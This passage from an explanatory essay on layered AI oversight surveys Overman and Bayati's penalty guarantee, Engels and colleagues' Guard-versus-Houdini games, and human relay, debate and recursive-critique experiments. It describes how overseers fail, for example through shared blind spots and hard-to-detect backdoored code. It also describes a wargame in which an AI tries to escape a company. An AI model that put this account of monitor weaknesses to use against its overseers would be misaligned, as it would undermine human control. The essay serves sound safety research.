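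Unusually, the theorem allows rounds to depend on one another, which is useful when a model can adapt to earlier questions. It assumes that the claim is either true or false and does not change during the review. Someone must also supply f and h, and both must hold after any conversation the model might steer the person into. For a conference schedule, the organizer can establish f by listing every requirement and drawing one at random to check against fixed records. If there are J requirements and one is violated, each draw finds it with probability 1/J.

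At δ = 5%, the method needs about three times J random checks, even if the person never makes a mistake. That is feasible for some schedules, but not for an obfuscated argument with 10¹⁰⁰ places to hide an error.

The other guarantee comes from Overman and Bayati, whose penalty for departing from a cautious default rises after each bad outcome. It limits how often bad outcomes occur over a long series of actions. Let α be the target rate of bad outcomes and let K measure how far the penalty's weight must rise before the system always chooses the default, counted in adjustment steps. After t actions, the average loss is at most

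α + (K + 1)/t

With α = 5% and K = 20, the limit is 26% after 100 actions and 5.2% after 10,000. The limit holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses.

The overseers do not have to be accurate or independent. If they barely distinguish harmful actions from the default, the penalty's weight has to rise further, and the system loses more of its usefulness before it becomes safe. But the proof requires at least one overseer to score any given alternative differently from the default. If all of them share a blind spot and give a harmful action exactly the default's score, the action receives no penalty at any weight, so this method fails to prevent it, as a majority vote would.

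The proof also assumes that the default never causes a loss and that the system observes each loss exactly. Overman and Bayati show that limited delays and random errors in those observations weaken the guarantee only slightly. Consistently overlooking losses is more serious, because the weight then responds only to observed losses. They also say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which an average rate can conceal and which the system may have no chance to learn from.

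## What experiments with layered oversight have measured

Nobody appears to have tested recursive quantilization itself. Experiments on other kinds of layered oversight have measured how often overseers fail, whereas the calculations in the previous section used assumed rates. Most of these experiments involve either a single link of a chain or a tree with only a few levels.

### One overseer against a stronger system

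In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often a weaker language model can successfully oversee a stronger one. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to prevent a bad outcome, and a Houdini, which tries to cause it. They used 14 models, from a small Llama model to the version of ChatGPT-4o available in early 2025. With a few exceptions, every model played both roles in four games.

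| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As the villagers, find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | Both roles improve, Guards faster |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right after three rounds | Guards improve, Houdinis do not |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program that the Houdini has altered to fail on one chosen input | Houdinis improve much faster than Guards |
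| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company in a simulated crisis | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change |

The results of each game give every model two Elo ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Players with equal ratings have an even chance of winning, and a player with a 400-point lead wins 10 games in 11. Engels and colleagues plotted these ratings against each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill to stay flat among models too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once play is perfect. Results from a simple counting game with a known winning strategy followed this pattern.

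In Backdoor Code, which used 225 programs, stronger Houdinis did better because they more often produced a working backdoor, not because their working backdoors were harder to detect. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not become more misleading. However, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the questions stayed equally difficult throughout. The better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

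### A chain of Guards

When one Guard is too weak for the target system, developers could use several in succession. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so if the steps are independent, the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

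Adding links narrows the gap that each Guard has to bridge, but it also adds chances to fail. Suppose the target is 400 points above the first trusted model in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Let A be a Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. With n equal steps, the chain succeeds with probability

P(n) = [1 + 10^((400/n − A)/400)]⁻ⁿ

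| Number of steps | Guards have a 300-point advantage | Guards have no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 9% |
| 2 | 41% | 6% |
| 3 | 38% | 3% |
| 4 | 33% | 2% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.03% |

Even with the advantage, a single Guard is 100 points behind the target and wins 36% of the time. With two steps, each Guard is 100 points ahead of its opponent and wins 64% of the time, so both win 41% of the time. With three steps, each Guard wins 72% of the time, but the chance that all three win falls to about 37%. Without the advantage, each extra step lowers the chance that every Guard wins.

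Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when equally able Guards and Houdinis are evenly matched and both slopes equal one. As the Guards' advantage grows without limit, the best number of steps approaches 2.3 for a 400-point gap and 8.6 for a 1,500-point gap. A chain needs a whole number of steps, so two is best for the 400-point gap, but even in this limit two steps fail only about 37% less often than one.

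Engels and colleagues used their measured slopes to estimate success rates for the four games, choosing the best number of steps. At a gap of 400 points, the estimates are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Larger gaps lower these rates further. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, the Houdinis' steeper slope gives them the advantage, and one step is best again.

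These are predictions, since nobody ran a chain. The models tested span only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so a 400-point gap is outside the measured range. The researchers also told the Houdinis to misbehave, and models that develop hidden aims in training might act differently. More fundamentally, the chain requires a Guard to turn a stronger model into a trustworthy overseer, which is a different task from exposing an opponent to win at Mafia.

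The links may also depend on one another, and Engels and colleagues note that this could make errors either accumulate or shrink. Suppose two links each hold 64% of the time. If they always hold or fail together, the chain succeeds 64% of the time, compared with 41% if they are independent. Shared weaknesses undermine a majority vote, but they can do less damage in a chain, which fails if any link fails.

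A developer who repeats the whole process faces the risk again each time. If a chain fails with probability f and developers run one every τ years, the chance of no failure in t years is (1 − f)^(t/τ). At one run a year and a 10% failure rate, that chance falls to one half in about six and a half years.

### Splitting work among people

Researchers have run chains and trees with human volunteers. The early work tested whether people can divide hard problems, as iterated amplification assumes they can. In a progress update, Ought (2018) described two web apps for these tests. Mosaic required people to divide questions recursively, while Relay let them find their own ways to split up a task.

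In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteer programmers used Relay between September and November 2018. Each programmer worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next, who had seen none of the earlier work. One of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in 48 total hours of work. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem started, but the effort was very uneven, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people.

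The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because one line of code still contained a mistake at the end. Ten minutes was too short for a player to understand both the problem and the program well enough to find it. One player recalled spending the whole turn reading ten pages of notes. Progress was easier when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work, and experienced teams might do better. Still, the 41-player chain shows that an error can survive many inspections if no inspector has enough context to recognise it.

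Ought (2020) then tested small trees for evaluating arguments. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and the subclaims with quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that undermined them. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

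| What the judges could use | Correct verdicts | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 69% | 91% | 42% |

The main analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. Trees with subclaims produced 34 correct verdicts out of 49, compared with 33 out of 51 for those without, so the experiment cannot show that the extra level helped. Ought also chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each depth, which makes all three results look better.

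The judges disagreed widely, so the choice of rule mattered greatly. The best rule for the deeper trees rejected a step if roughly the most sceptical judge gave it less than a 23% chance of being valid. A rule based on the median judge, with a threshold of 75%, was right only 55% of the time. Heeding a lone objector seems to have worked better in these trees than following the median judge, though a rule fitted to so few trees may not work on new ones.

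Many errors arose because dividing the work removed information. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quoted words "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The full review made clear that the activists were adults, but the evidence was too scattered for a short quotation to convey. In eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted under Ought's middle setting, judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing, which is hard to notice when a judge sees only one step.

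In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same kind of division to a longer task, using trained models for most of the work. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then those summaries, and so on up to a whole book. People could give feedback on any step without reading the book, because they only had to compare a summary with the text it condensed. The researchers tested the models on 40 popular books, with raters who had read them. The summaries were generally sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of the books. Early chapters are summarised without reference to later ones, so their summaries may omit details that matter only because of what follows.

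### Critiques of critiques

An overseer who can see the whole problem avoids that loss of context. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), two people answer a question, and a critic reads both answers and gives a verdict. A second-order critic reads the answers and two critiques of them, and a third-order critic also reads two second-order critiques. Wen and colleagues propose that each level of criticism is easier than the one below, as checking a proof can be easier than writing it.

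The experiment used 32 graduates and 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks. Only two tasks included third-order critiques. The last column shows the best result from a majority vote among lower-level answers or critiques that together took about as much effort as one third-order critique.

| Task | Answer | Critique | Second-order critique | Third-order critique | Best majority vote |
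|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 91.2% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% | 63.3% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but voting also produced most of the gain over a single answer. The remaining advantage of third-order criticism is about two or three of the 64 questions. On the other three tasks, second-order criticism was zero to about three percentage points more accurate than a vote among first-order critics that took the same effort. The results support the claim that people can use critiques, but only weakly support a further benefit from critiquing the critiques.

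The method also takes less work than a full tree. A tree with two separate inputs at every node would need 15 pieces of work to produce one third-order critique, while this method needs seven because all the critics share the same two original answers. The drawback is that if both answers contain the same mistake, every critic receives it.

Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers and critiques from two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, on mathematics and English questions that most of the people found too hard. On the mathematics questions, people working alone were right 43.8% of the time and the larger model 63.3%. People who read that model's answers reached 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques reached 70.3%. With another level of critique, their accuracy fell to 65.6%. In three of the four combinations of model and subject, people did worse at the third order than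 at the second, so accuracy did not improve steadily as it had in the all-human experiment.

These experiments left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This let researchers see whether criticism helped, but it also removed the cases in which every answer shares the same error. The gains therefore apply to mistakes that a model makes only some of the time.

AI critics working without people did much worse. In most tests, their critiques improved little, if at all, on the original answers. Wen and colleagues also sorted the results of two models by whether the critic's inputs were correct.

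| Inputs to a first-order critic | Gemma 2 9B correct | Qwen2.5 14B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One correct, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

In the previous section's model of good and poor QASs, errors shrink from level to level only if one good input and one poor one lead to a good result more than half the time. In the middle row, Qwen's 55.5% is barely above that threshold and Gemma's 42.3% is below it. If 30% of Qwen's answers were wrong, and errors in the two inputs were independent, one level of criticism would reduce the error rate only to about 28%. When both inputs are wrong, the critic almost never gives a correct answer. Both models are small by current standards, so stronger critics may do better, but the success rate with one good and one poor input is the figure to measure when testing them.

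### Voting on every step

Errors are easier to remove when a task consists of small steps with one right answer each. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A language model chose one move at a time, given only the current state and the strategy. The system sampled answers for each move until one led the others by a set number of votes, and it discarded answers with signs of unreliability, such as excessive length. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

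A calculation shows why voting can have such a large effect. Suppose each answer is wrong 0.2% of the time, independently, and all wrong answers agree. Without voting, the chain would make its first mistake after about 500 moves on average. If a move must lead by three votes, the chance of choosing the wrong one is

1 / (1 + (0.998/0.002)³) ≈ 8 in a billion

The chance of any mistake over the whole puzzle is then below 1%. The number of votes needed grows slowly with the length of the task, because each extra vote in the required lead makes a mistake about 500 times less likely.

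How far this generalizes is open to dispute, because the puzzle suits the method unusually well. A known strategy divides it into steps, every step has one correct move, and each model needs to know almost nothing about the earlier steps. The programmers in the relay had none of these advantages. Christiano's agents could not vote in this way either, because they had 99 good answers to choose from.

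The calculation also requires errors to be random. If the model consistently misread one position in 100,000, the puzzle would contain about ten such positions, and more votes would only reinforce the errors. The result shows that occasional random errors need not make long chains fail, but not that voting can find a good way to divide an unfamiliar problem.

### Overseers who know the system's answer

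In most layered schemes, the person sees the AI system's verdict before giving their own. This could make people less likely to correct errors that AI systems share, even though people learned in a different way. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of how seeing the AI's verdict first affects human judgement. The questions concerned medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

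In the first study, 192 people answered four two-choice questions each, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. The model's direct answer was right for three of the four. People were right about 55% of the time alone and 71% with its help, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its direct answers.

These figures imply that people corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, or 38%, but rejected about 18% of its right ones. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, people rejected more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. If these rates stayed the same as models improved, the problem would get worse. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the team would be right only 80% of the time.

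Some of the corrections also depended on weaknesses that a better model might not have, and errors would be harder to expose in a model that answered consistently. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model's replies supported the right answer when people questioned it. In 40, people found contradictions in its replies, combined information from several questions, or both.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. This half was right 73% of the time and the other half 74%, which is not a significant difference. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to help, so better guidance might have achieved more.

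Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them on average, even when the answers were wrong. The same happened with a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A long answer contains many true statements, and people may have trusted its conclusion more each time they verified one.

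A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the people with AI assistance, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and two of the others did very badly. But if people who haven't seen the model's answer make different mistakes from the model, they would be a better check on it than equally accurate people who have.

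Earlier results were more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people giving their own answer when they had knowledge the model lacked and accepting the model's answer otherwise. That advantage will shrink as models learn more.

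Showing people the case for both sides may help them when the model is wrong. In the first study, half the participants read an argument for each answer before talking to the model. They were no more accurate overall than the other participants, but they did better when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the benefit did not recur in the second study, which used research questions instead of opposing arguments. Recchia and colleagues note a similar result in Kenton and colleagues (2024), where weak language models acted as the judges. Those judges also did better with a debate than with one side's argument when the stronger model was wrong, but worse when it was right.
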